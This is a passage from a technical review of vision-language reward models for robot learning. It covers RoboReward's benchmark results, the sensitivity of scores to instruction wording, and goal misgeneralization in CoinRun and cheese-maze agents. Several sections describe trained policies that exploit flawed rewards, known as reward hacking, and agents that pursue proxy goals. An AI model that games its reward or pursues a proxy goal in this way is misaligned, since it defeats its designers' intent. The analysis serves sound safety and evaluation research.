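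One person reviewed each test example, and the researchers discarded any whose score the reviewer rejected. The final test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples. Reviewers saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's justification for it, which probably made them more likely to agree. Because each example had only one reviewer, the researchers could not measure how often people would disagree. They also discarded disputed examples instead of correcting them, so the invented failures in the test set are all cases where GPT-5 mini and a person agreed. This probably favours GPT-5 mini in the comparison, as well as RoboReward, which learned from labels made in the same way.

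### Comparing 22 models

The researchers measured each model's average error, the average distance between its scores and the correct ones. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. The table shows nine of the 22 models.

| Rank | Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
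| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The overall error is the average of the errors on 23 groups of videos, weighted equally. RoboArena is only one of these groups, but it supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 examples, including the natural failures. The extra training reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's overall error by about 25%, but its RoboArena error by only about 9%.

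When the researchers trained the smaller model without the invented failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its RoboArena error hardly changed (from 0.806 to 0.797). They conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one kind of robot, are too narrow to learn from alone. Alternatively, training on invented failures may mostly help a model recognise other invented failures.

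A separate test suggests that RoboReward learned something more general. Liang and colleagues collected 976 new recordings with six kinds of robots and hands, and checked whether each model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order. On a scale from −1 to 1, RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47, while a method that prompted GPT-5 mini with shuffled frames scored 0.19. The 4B model did slightly better than the 8B model here, although its error on RoboRewardBench was much higher.

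Accuracy also varies widely between robots and scenes. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel. On videos of a robot setting a table or making coffee, its error was 1.200, while Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.100. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.211 to 1.366. So the overall ranking is a poor guide to which model would work best on a particular robot.

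### General-purpose models since then

General-purpose models have since caught up on this benchmark. Memmel and colleagues list errors of 0.66 for GPT-5.5 and 0.63 for the same model at a higher reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra also reached 0.63 with their method of describing the video before judging it. On Liang and colleagues' recordings, its rank agreement was 0.714, compared with 0.648 for Robometer. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Gemini 4 Argon had trained on those recordings, because it was the only recent model their method didn't improve on that test.

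An average error of about two-thirds of a level can still include serious mistakes. A model could get this average by being one level off in two-thirds of cases, or by giving 5 instead of 1 in one case out of six and being right in the rest. The second pattern would be much more dangerous in a reward model. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 instead of 1 to a robot that had failed to open a drawer. When prompted to describe the video, it wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled, but neither had clearly happened.

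The wording of an instruction can also change the score a model gives a video. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* tested this on 2,390 robot videos from RoboRewardBench, with 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. One model scored the same video 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The table shows how often each model gave a video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5), depending on the wording.

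| Model | Different words, same structure | Action rewritten as goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3.4% | 8.6% |

RoboReward has an advantage here because the videos come from its own benchmark. Among the general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Flash's scores were closer to the correct ones than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but they were inconsistent more often.

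### Training policies in simulation and on a robot

Before building its dataset, RoboReward ran experiments in Robomimic, a simulator with its own hand-written rewards. It fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict those rewards from video, then used the predictions to train policies for three tasks. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's exact success check. Policies trained on a predicted success or failure did significantly worse, which is one reason RoboReward's scores have five levels. The model was trained to match the hand-written rewards, and the policies were also judged by them, so this experiment couldn't have shown that the model captured the designer's intent better.

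The researchers trained a policy on a physical robot arm for two tasks that were new to both the policy and the reward model. A person gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates in per cent over 20 trials.

| Reward used in training | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
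| Person's judgement | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

Training with RoboReward led to five fewer successful trials than training with the person's rewards on the first task, and two fewer on the second. With so few trials, chance could explain either gap. RoboReward's lead over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is more convincing, at eight trials on the first task and seven on the second. The person's rewards contained less detail about partial progress than RoboReward's, so they are unlikely to have led to more successes because they were easier to learn from.

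RoboReward probably benefited from training data that included thousands of examples from the same kind of robot arm. The learning algorithm, DSRL, probably helped too. It kept the pretrained policy fixed and learned only which random noise to feed into it. This limits the robot to behaviour the policy can already produce, so it has fewer ways to find the reward model's mistakes than an agent that starts from scratch. Training was also short, at 6,000 steps, or as few as 86 full-length attempts.

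### Copying a hand-written reward

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a much smaller model to reproduce hand-written dense rewards. They recorded both expert and random behaviour in 24 tasks from Meta-World+, an updated version of the Metaworld benchmark, and trained the model on pairs of moments with different rewards. The model sees two camera images and a sentence, and outputs a score s. For each pair, the penalty is

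log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₀)/τ))

where s₁ is the score of the moment that the hand-written formula rates higher, and τ is a setting that controls how sharply the penalty changes. The formula therefore determines every correct answer. If a task's formula has an unnecessary grasping term, as Sweep Into's does, a perfect copy will reward grasping too. The experiment can show that camera images contain enough information to estimate such a reward, which would be useful on a physical robot, but it can't show better capture of intent.

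Copying the formula does avoid one problem with learning from demonstrations. Many reward models are trained as if each moment of a successful video were better than the one before. In one task, the expert moved the arm away from a drawer before pushing the drawer shut. A model trained on the order of frames would learn to reward moving away, but Krack and colleagues' model lowered its score during that part.

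Their model was trained on opening that drawer but not on closing it. On closing it, the model's accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 93% to 51%, about chance. Part of the fall comes from the hand-written reward for closing the drawer, which gives almost no credit for partial progress, so it is unclear how wrong the model was.

To train policies, Krack and colleagues kept the exact success check and used the model only for potential-based shaping. They tried eight of the tasks used to train the reward model. Most were solvable only with the model's shaping or the original dense reward, and none of the rewards worked on the assembly task. Shaping from images lacks the usual guarantee of leaving the best policies unchanged, because two different states can look identical.

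### Comparing training objectives

Reward models differ in their data, their underlying model and the objective used to train them, so it is hard to tell what makes one better than another. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned the same model on the same 132 demonstrations with six different objectives. The simplest did best. This *triplet loss* requires a later frame to match the instruction better than an earlier one by at least a margin α:

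penalty = max(0, early similarity − late similarity + α)

With similarities of 0.20 and 0.25 and a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 0.05. It disappears once the gap reaches 0.1.

On three tasks left out of training, the model trained this way ordered 68.9% of pairs correctly. The other five objectives scored between 52.1% and 66.4%, and the model without fine-tuning scored 46.9%. The benchmark's hand-written reward determined the correct order, so these figures measure agreement with that reward. None of the objectives produced scores that reliably followed an expert opening a door. Roy and colleagues simplified some of the published methods and trained no policies, so the results don't show which objective would make the best reward.

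They suggest that much of the apparent progress in reward models may come from better data and architectures. Liang and colleagues' results partly support this. Their training method reached a rank agreement of 0.55 using RoboReward's data, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B. Using their own million recordings raised it to 0.64, so the new data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain over RoboReward 4B.

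### Learning from a model's reward alone

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *SOLE-R1*, where robots start from random behaviour and get no reward except a model's. Their own 8-billion-parameter model writes out what has changed in the video and then estimates progress. Robots trained on its estimates reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, most of them simulated. Robots trained with GPT-5 reached that level on 7 tasks, and those trained with Gemini on 5. With Robometer or RoboReward, robots almost never succeeded outside the Metaworld tasks.

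GPT-5 therefore did better than RoboReward in this test, although RoboReward 8B had been more accurate on RoboRewardBench. Scoring an untrained robot's clumsy attempts may require different abilities from scoring the more competent attempts in that benchmark.

Schroeder and colleagues validated the rewards by comparing each model's highest progress estimates with the highest true reward the robot earned. When robots failed using rewards from GPT-5 or Gemini, the model's estimates were usually high, which indicates reward hacking. When robots failed using rewards from SOLE-R1, the estimates were more often low, so they reflected the failure but had not given the robot enough guidance.

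There was no comparison with robots trained on a hand-written reward. Hand-written formulas also helped define progress for SOLE-R1. For its simulated training videos, the researchers calculated progress from the distances between gripper and object and between object and goal, with weights tuned to the task.

### From accurate scores to good training

RoboReward found a strong correlation (0.83) in Robomimic between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of policies trained with it. The comparison mostly used versions of one model saved at different points in its training. It shows that a well-trained reward model is better than a poorly trained one, but it is weaker evidence about how to choose between two good ones.

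It also matters what a reward model is accurate at. Liang and colleagues trained one version of their model only to predict progress in successful videos. Its scores rose with time almost as reliably as the full model's (a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94), but it was much worse at ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts (its agreement with the correct ranking was 0.31, compared with 0.64). In a smaller version of this experiment, policies learned faster from the model that ranked attempts better.

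*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) gives another sign that the accuracy of reward models matters. The researchers checked their reward models on about 10,000 simulated attempts with known outcomes from each of four groups of tasks. Policies trained on the models' rewards improved least on the group where the models did worst, though four groups are too few to establish a pattern.

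Even an accurate judge can give mostly false rewards if successes are rare. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 recordings of real robots, half of them successes. It recognised 66% of the successes and wrongly passed 10% of the failures, so 33 of the 38 recordings it passed were successes. But the policy in the toy monkey experiment initially succeeded in 5% of its attempts. At the same error rates, 1,000 attempts by that policy would earn 33 correct rewards and 95 false ones.

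Training also changes which attempts the model has to judge. In their drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues used a standard result for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, each kind of attempt ends up with a share proportional to

starting share × exp(r/β)

where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 10% of a robot's attempts succeed and score 4, 89% fail and score 1, and 1% fail in an unusual way that the model scores as 5. If the correct scores are 5 for success and 1 for failure, the average error is only 0.14, far lower than any model's on RoboRewardBench. With β = 1, successes rise to 58% of attempts and the unusual failures to 16%. With β = 0.25, which allows much stronger optimisation, successes make up only 15% and the unusual failures 85%.

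This calculation is only a first approximation, because real training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed, but it explains why overall accuracy can be a poor guide. Across a set of Luo and colleagues' drawer runs, the increase in wrong-drawer failures had almost no correlation (0.10) with the model's ability to tell those failures from successes, but a correlation of 0.80 with how far the failures scored above the average attempt.

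## CoinRun, a correct reward and a wrong goal

Agents can learn the wrong goal even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. In the video game CoinRun, the reward is correct, but agents trained on it learn to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin they are supposed to collect. A vision-language model that recognised the coin perfectly would produce the same agents, because it would give the same rewards during training. It could help if it changed what the agents experience, for example by scoring new levels where the coin is somewhere else.

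### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents perform on levels they didn't see in training. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills it. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so designers can train agents on as many different ones as they like.

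Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The layouts varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end of the level. In tests with the coin in a random accessible place, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous example of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

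The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall rather than just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, the agent passed through and kept moving right. The learning algorithm also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The correct reward had therefore produced two proxy goals in the same agent, moving right in its actions and reaching the wall in its critic.

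The coin often lies on the agent's route, so how often the agent collects it is a poor measure of whether the agent is looking for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, and their agents scored about the same whether or not the coin was visible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a standard agent collected 59.1% of the moved coins, while a script that only ran and jumped to the right collected 55.5%. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

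The agent's network may not represent the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a helper program to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. A helper given the game's images handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's internal representation did so 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the training, which never required the network to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

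### Coins in other places

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far from the end the coin could be. Spreading coins evenly over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere, so the agents had learned more than a wider range of positions to visit.

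None of these changes altered the reward function. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within increasingly large regions around one corner. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Replacing the coin check with a perfect judge

Suppose a designer replaces CoinRun's coin check with a perfect vision-language judge, which looks at the screen and gives a reward of 10 when the character collects the coin and 0 otherwise. One agent trains with the coin check and another with the judge, using the same levels, learning algorithm and random seed.

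1. Both agents start with the same network parameters on the same level, so they choose the same first action and reach the same next state.
2. The check and the judge give this transition the same reward, so both agents record the same state, action, reward and next state.
3. The learning algorithm calculates its update from these records. Identical records give identical updates, so the two networks still have the same parameters.
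4. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the finished policies are identical.
5. Identical policies behave the same way on every test level, including those where the coin has moved.

The agent trained with the perfect judge therefore also runs past the coin. The judge would give no reward for this, but training is over by then, so the reward no longer affects the policy.

This holds exactly only if the rewards are numerically equal. A judge that gave 1 instead of 10 might lead to slightly different updates. Rounding errors can also make two runs drift apart, but there is no reason to expect them to push the agent towards the coin.

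Even a judge that couldn't recognise a coin might produce the same policy as one that recognised coins perfectly, because a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level matches the coin check throughout training. You can't tell from good performance on the training levels which judge the designer used. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the feedback is underspecified rather than incorrect, because it is consistent with more than one goal.

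*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about rewards learned from data. Even unlimited comparisons of complete episodes provide no information about the reward for transitions that no episode in that environment can reach. If the learned reward is then used in an environment with very different reachable states, it depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

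This matters for methods such as RL-VLM-F, which train a reward network on images from the agent's own practice. In CoinRun, those images would show the coin only at the end of the level, so the network could learn to reward reaching the end instead of getting the coin, even if the vision-language model labelled every pair correctly. A pretrained model that scores each image directly is less prone to this error because it has seen coins in other places.

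Rewards inferred from an expert's choices can be ambiguous even when the new environment has the same states. Suppose an action leads to state A or B with equal probability. A true reward of 1 for each state and a learned reward of 3 for A and −1 for B both average 1, so the expert's choices can't distinguish them. If B becomes nine times as likely as A in the new environment, the true reward still averages 1, but the learned one averages 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6. An agent trained on the learned reward would then avoid an action the designer values.

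### How agents choose between goals that fit the reward

When several goals fit the reward equally well, other features of training determine which one the agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with 108 agents in mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, with a correct reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Most then trained on a second object. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first.

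The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between these objects in training. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences.

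Langosco and colleagues found the opposite pattern in one of their mazes. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so a designer can't assume that shape will always matter more than colour. The persistence of early preferences also suggests that a pretrained robot policy could keep a proxy goal from its earlier training, even if the final-stage reward is accurate.

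### When a different reward would change the policy

The argument above requires the two rewards to agree on every transition that training reaches, and real judges rarely match an exact check that closely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, the model gave rewards before the nut was on the peg, so the robot's training went differently than it would have with an exact check. A more faithful reward would also have changed the training of the boat that circled in a lagoon.

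A dense reward can also make a difference. *MARVL* (2026) gives a common way to add one:

r = r_task + ρ · r_VLM

where ρ sets the weight of the model's score. Even if r_task is an exact coin check, the extra score changes the updates and may lead the agent to explore different places. It probably wouldn't fix CoinRun, though. The coin is always at the right-hand end in training, so a score for getting closer to it also rewards moving right. Potential-based shaping wouldn't favour the coin either, because a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end can both be optimal on the training levels, and shaping leaves them both optimal. Nor can exploration help, since no training level has a coin anywhere else.

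In other environments, agents can reach informative situations through their own actions. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available as protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, and in longer test episodes they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. A dense reward that helped agents destroy the monsters sooner might have exposed them to such periods even in short episodes.

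The argument also depends on the policy not using the reward function after training. An agent that used the judge to compare possible plans in a new level could benefit because the judge can recognise the coin there. But just letting the agent see its reward may not be enough, as the experiment with coloured spheres showed.

### Using a judge on new levels

An accurate judge that is inexpensive to run would be most useful for scoring new situations where the coin is not at the end of the level. The table shows the expected result of each kind of reward.

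| Reward | Coin always at the end | Coin often elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Exact coin check | Agent runs to the end | Agent learns to seek the coin |
| Perfect judge | Agent runs to the end | Agent learns to seek the coin |
| Reward for reaching the end | Agent runs to the end | Agent still runs to the end |

The CoinRun experiments support the first row, and the other two rows are predictions. Replacing the check with a perfect judge changes nothing in either column. The improvement comes from adding new levels, not from scoring the old data more faithfully. The new levels still need a faithful reward, because rewarding the agent for reaching the end of the level would teach the wrong goal again.

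In CoinRun, the exact check also works on the new levels, so a judge has no advantage over it. A physical robot may have no such check, and then a person would have to label every new situation. A vision-language model could make it practical to label enough of them.

Armstrong and colleagues showed that this might take little labelling. Their algorithm, ACE, first learned from ordinary levels which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions. One was high at the end of the level and the other at the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each. After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.7% of the coins, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, with no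 human choice, collected 65.4%.

A vision-language model could plausibly make that choice instead of the person. But the choice was useful only because the agent had already visited levels where the candidates disagreed. ACE is also proprietary, so the result is hard for others to reproduce.

Relying on an agent to notice an unfamiliar situation may not work. Trinh and colleagues let agents ask an expert for help when their choice of action was uncertain. This improved results, but the agents mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when they came across the misplaced coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better.

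### Finding the levels that matter

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) kept the reward correct and compared ways of choosing the training levels. In the paper, a level is "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the true one. The usual method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed mixture and trains the agent for high average return.

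Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that ignores the true goal in those levels can lose at most 0.01 in average return. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can exist whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin for error. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find it.

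Their alternative uses *regret*, which is the best return possible on a level minus the return the agent actually gets:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

An adversary, a second program that works against the agent, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. If the agent ignores the true goal, the adversary can give it only distinguishing levels, so its average regret could be close to 1 instead of 0.01. In the paper's idealised setting, any policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum also gets within 0.01 of the best return on every mixture of the available levels.

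These methods were tested in three grid worlds, each with a mouse in a maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests, and the proxy goal was collecting more keys than it needed. Domain randomization produced the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every task.

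Regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. All of them learned the right goal in the corner task when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to levels with high regret. It was robust in all three tasks when given the exact best return for each level, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

That exact return came from a program that solved each maze, and such a program is rarely available in practice. The practical version of ACCEL estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level minus its current average return on that level. In the key task, agents rarely got a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, so this estimate was often too low, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. When the starting mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could work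 only if its edits could create some.

These methods also assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, where the cheese is not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong on these unusual levels, and a vision-language judge could make this problem better or worse. Suppose a judge mistakenly gave full reward for reaching the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The highest return and the agent's current return would both be 1, so the estimated regret would be 0. The adversary would then drop the levels that could have corrected the agent. Testing the judge's accuracy on ordinary episodes wouldn't reveal this fault, because the cheese is almost always in the corner there.

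### Tests that come close

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on a vision-language model's reward while the goal and a proxy always appeared together, then separated them to see which the policy pursued. MineCLIP's tests in new weather and terrain didn't separate the two. Jiang and Lu's test with sand and dirt came closer, but its instructions were unfamiliar to the agents, so their mistakes may not reflect a wrong goal. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a maze to test a reward based on a language model's preferences, but that model reads only text.

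Robots trained without any reward can fail in much the same way as the CoinRun agent. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) describes policies trained on demonstrations in which the target object was always in one of two places. When the researchers moved the target elsewhere, the arm went to the old location, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket. The result shows that an object's usual position can become a proxy for the object in the kind of tabletop task where researchers often use foundation-model rewards. Because the policies learned by imitation, it doesn't show what would have happened with such a reward.

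A direct test in CoinRun would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one group of agents with the coin check and another with a vision-language model's reward, keeping the levels, network and learning algorithm the same, and then move the coin. They would also need to run the vision-language model on the test levels to tell whether a failure came from a wrong reward or a wrong goal. If the model's rewards matched the coin check throughout training, they should produce no improvement, so any gain would have to come from differences between the two rewards during training.

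## GPT-4 preferences in a maze, a test on a misgeneralized goal

At least one experiment has used a foundation model's preferences to correct an agent that had learned the wrong goal. Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in or near one corner of a maze. They then replaced its reward with one learned from GPT-4's judgements. In seven of ten settings, the mouse got better at finding cheese in other places. But GPT-4 had judged episodes from mazes where the cheese had moved, and those episodes may have helped more than the judgements did.

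### Cheese near the corner

The mazes come from Procgen, a collection of games that also includes CoinRun. A program generates each maze, and the mouse gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else. During training, the cheese is always within a region in the upper right corner, but in the test, which Langosco and colleagues designed, it can be anywhere.

Barj and Sautory varied the size of this region from 1 to 10. At size 1 the cheese is always in the corner, so a mouse that just heads for the corner gets the full reward. In a larger region the mouse has to look for the cheese for at least the last few steps, so the ordinary reward already favours a mouse that looks for the cheese.

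### Changing the reward during training

The method has five steps:

1. The mouse trains on the ordinary cheese reward for 50 million steps, two thirds of the planned 75 million.
2. The researchers record 300 episodes and show samples to GPT-4 as text, with numbers marking the walls, open paths, starting position and cheese. They ask where the mouse might fail to reach the cheese.
3. They generate mazes with the cheese in random places, run the mouse in them without training it, and record 158 episodes.
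4. GPT-4 compares 1,800 pairs of these episodes, and a small neural network learns a reward from its choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. The mouse trains on the new reward for the remaining 25 million steps. It does this in the original mazes, where the cheese is still near the corner.

The last step can also mix the two rewards:

r = λ · r_GPT + (1 − λ) · r_cheese

With λ = 0.5 they have equal weight. The full method uses λ = 1, which drops the cheese reward altogether.

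In 80% of queries at step 2, GPT-4's answer included the possibility that the mouse was confusing the cheese with its location. The researchers had made this easier by stating in the prompt that training worked and asking how the goal might fail elsewhere. In the published example, a change in the cheese's location is one of eight general possibilities, along with larger mazes, moving walls and fake cheeses. The researchers then acted on the one they already knew to be the problem. A fairer test would also show GPT-4 a mouse trained with cheese placed all over the maze and count how often its answers included the same warning.

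GPT-4's comparisons at step 4 depended partly on the order in which it saw the two episodes. It chose the second 56% of the time and the first 43%. If those figures cover both orders, its answer must have changed with the order for at least one pair in eight. To correct for this, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

On held-out pairs, the reward network identified only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences, but its own clear preferences matched GPT-4's at least 95% of the time. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, so they don't show how often the mouse reached the cheese in the preferred episode.

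### Gains in seven of ten settings

With the new reward, the mouse earned more in testing for regions of size 2 to 7 and size 9, with the largest gain at size 4. In the other three settings, it did about as well as with the ordinary reward. It still earned the maximum reward in its training mazes.

The lack of any gain at size 1 fits the argument about CoinRun, where a perfect judge gave the same rewards as the coin check throughout training. Barj and Sautory say their network learned to penalise a mouse that goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. This never happens in training at size 1, so the penalty cannot change the policy. They argue that in the largest regions the ordinary reward already teaches the mouse to look for cheese, so there is less to correct.

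The other results are hard to judge because the paper plots the test rewards but doesn't state the size of the gains, the number of training runs or how much the runs varied. If the new reward made no difference, the chance that it would do better in all seven settings that weren't near-ties is 1 in 128. But if the three near-ties were small losses, seven or more wins out of ten would happen by chance 17% of the time. Both calculations treat the settings as independent, but the paper describes only one set of 158 episodes and one reward network. If all ten settings used that network, they shared its errors.

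The baseline may also have trained for fewer steps. It trained on the ordinary reward for the full 75 million steps according to the main text, but for only 50 million according to the appendix, which is when the other mouse switched to GPT-4's reward. If the appendix is right, the mouse with GPT-4's reward trained for 50% longer, and extra training alone can sometimes help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a maze in which one training level in 1,000 separated the cheese from a dish. They found that agents gradually stopped pursuing the wrong goal when ordinary training continued beyond 200 million steps.

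The baseline also doesn't exactly repeat the original maze experiment, which used Procgen's hard setting and 200 million steps. Barj and Sautory say they kept the same training settings, but their appendix lists the easy setting.

### What GPT-4 had to judge

The prompt stated that the designer wanted the mouse to get to the cheese and be able to do so in other environments, so GPT-4 didn't have to infer the goal. The text map marked the cheese with the number 10. To tell whether a mouse had succeeded, GPT-4 only had to check whether the mouse's list of coordinates included that square.

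GPT-4 got this right on 77% of 100 test episodes, half of them successful. When Barj and Sautory asked it to solve 50 mazes itself, it solved only 10%, all of which needed three moves or fewer. GPT-4 could therefore recognise success at a task it mostly couldn't do, which they consider promising for *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are too hard for their supervisors. But a few lines of code could check the coordinates without error, so the maze is a poor example of a task that needs a supervisor like GPT-4.

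Even unreliable judgements can produce useful preferences. Suppose GPT-4 judged each episode in a pair separately and was right 77% of the time. When only one mouse had reached the cheese, GPT-4 would judge both episodes correctly 59% of the time and both incorrectly 5% of the time. In the remaining cases, it would rate them equally. It would therefore pick the successful mouse in about 11 of every 12 pairs where it had a preference.

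Current models would probably make far fewer mistakes on these maps. Their labels for whether the mouse reached the cheese would then be closer to those of the exact check, so there would be less reason to use a model.

### The missing comparison

The mouse trained on GPT-4's preferences benefited from information that the baseline never had. Its reward network learned from 158 episodes with the cheese in new places, while the baseline learned only from the original mazes. Barj and Sautory call their test zero-shot because the policy never trained in the new mazes, although its reward network did.

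The most useful control would label the same episodes with the ordinary cheese reward. Episodes where the mouse reached the cheese would rank above those where it didn't, and two successes or two failures would tie. The mouse reached the cheese within 50 steps in 46% of the episodes, so about half of all random pairs would have a clear winner (2 × 0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50). The researchers could then train a second reward network on these labels and use it for the last 25 million steps. If a mouse trained this way did as well as the one trained on GPT-4's preferences, the benefit came from the new episodes, but if it did worse, GPT-4 had added something, perhaps by ranking a near miss above a hopeless attempt.

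Other controls would answer related questions:

| Reward for the last third of training | What comparing it with GPT-4's reward would show |
|---|---|
| Learned from the cheese check on the same 158 episodes | Whether GPT-4's judgement adds anything |
| Learned from GPT-4's preferences in the original mazes | Whether the episodes with moved cheese are necessary |
| Learned from random labels | Whether any change of reward would help |
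| Ordinary cheese reward, in mazes with moved cheese | Whether training there directly works better |

The published experiment includes none of these. Its only baseline continues with the ordinary reward in the original mazes.

Random labels are a reasonable choice because the mouse was probably already earning close to the maximum by the time of the switch. The ordinary reward therefore gave it little reason to change, and almost any new reward would alter its behaviour. Barj and Sautory say that their method encourages exploration, and a mouse that explores more will find more cheese by accident. Even entirely wrong labels helped in Müller and Kudenko's door task.

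Barj and Sautory considered training directly in the new mazes but decided against it because they wanted a method for designers who have no reward function for the new environments or can't change the training environment. Designers could easily face either problem with a physical robot, but in the maze, as in CoinRun, the exact check works wherever the goal is.

There is some evidence that the ordinary reward would be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a version of their corner maze in which the cheese sometimes moved within a limited region around the corner. Standard training produced agents that did badly when the cheese was further from the corner, whatever the size of the region. Regret-based methods corrected this in some cases. These methods used the same ordinary reward and no foundation model, so the improvement came from practising more on the informative mazes.

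No one seems to have published a replication or any of the missing controls, although the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the paper.

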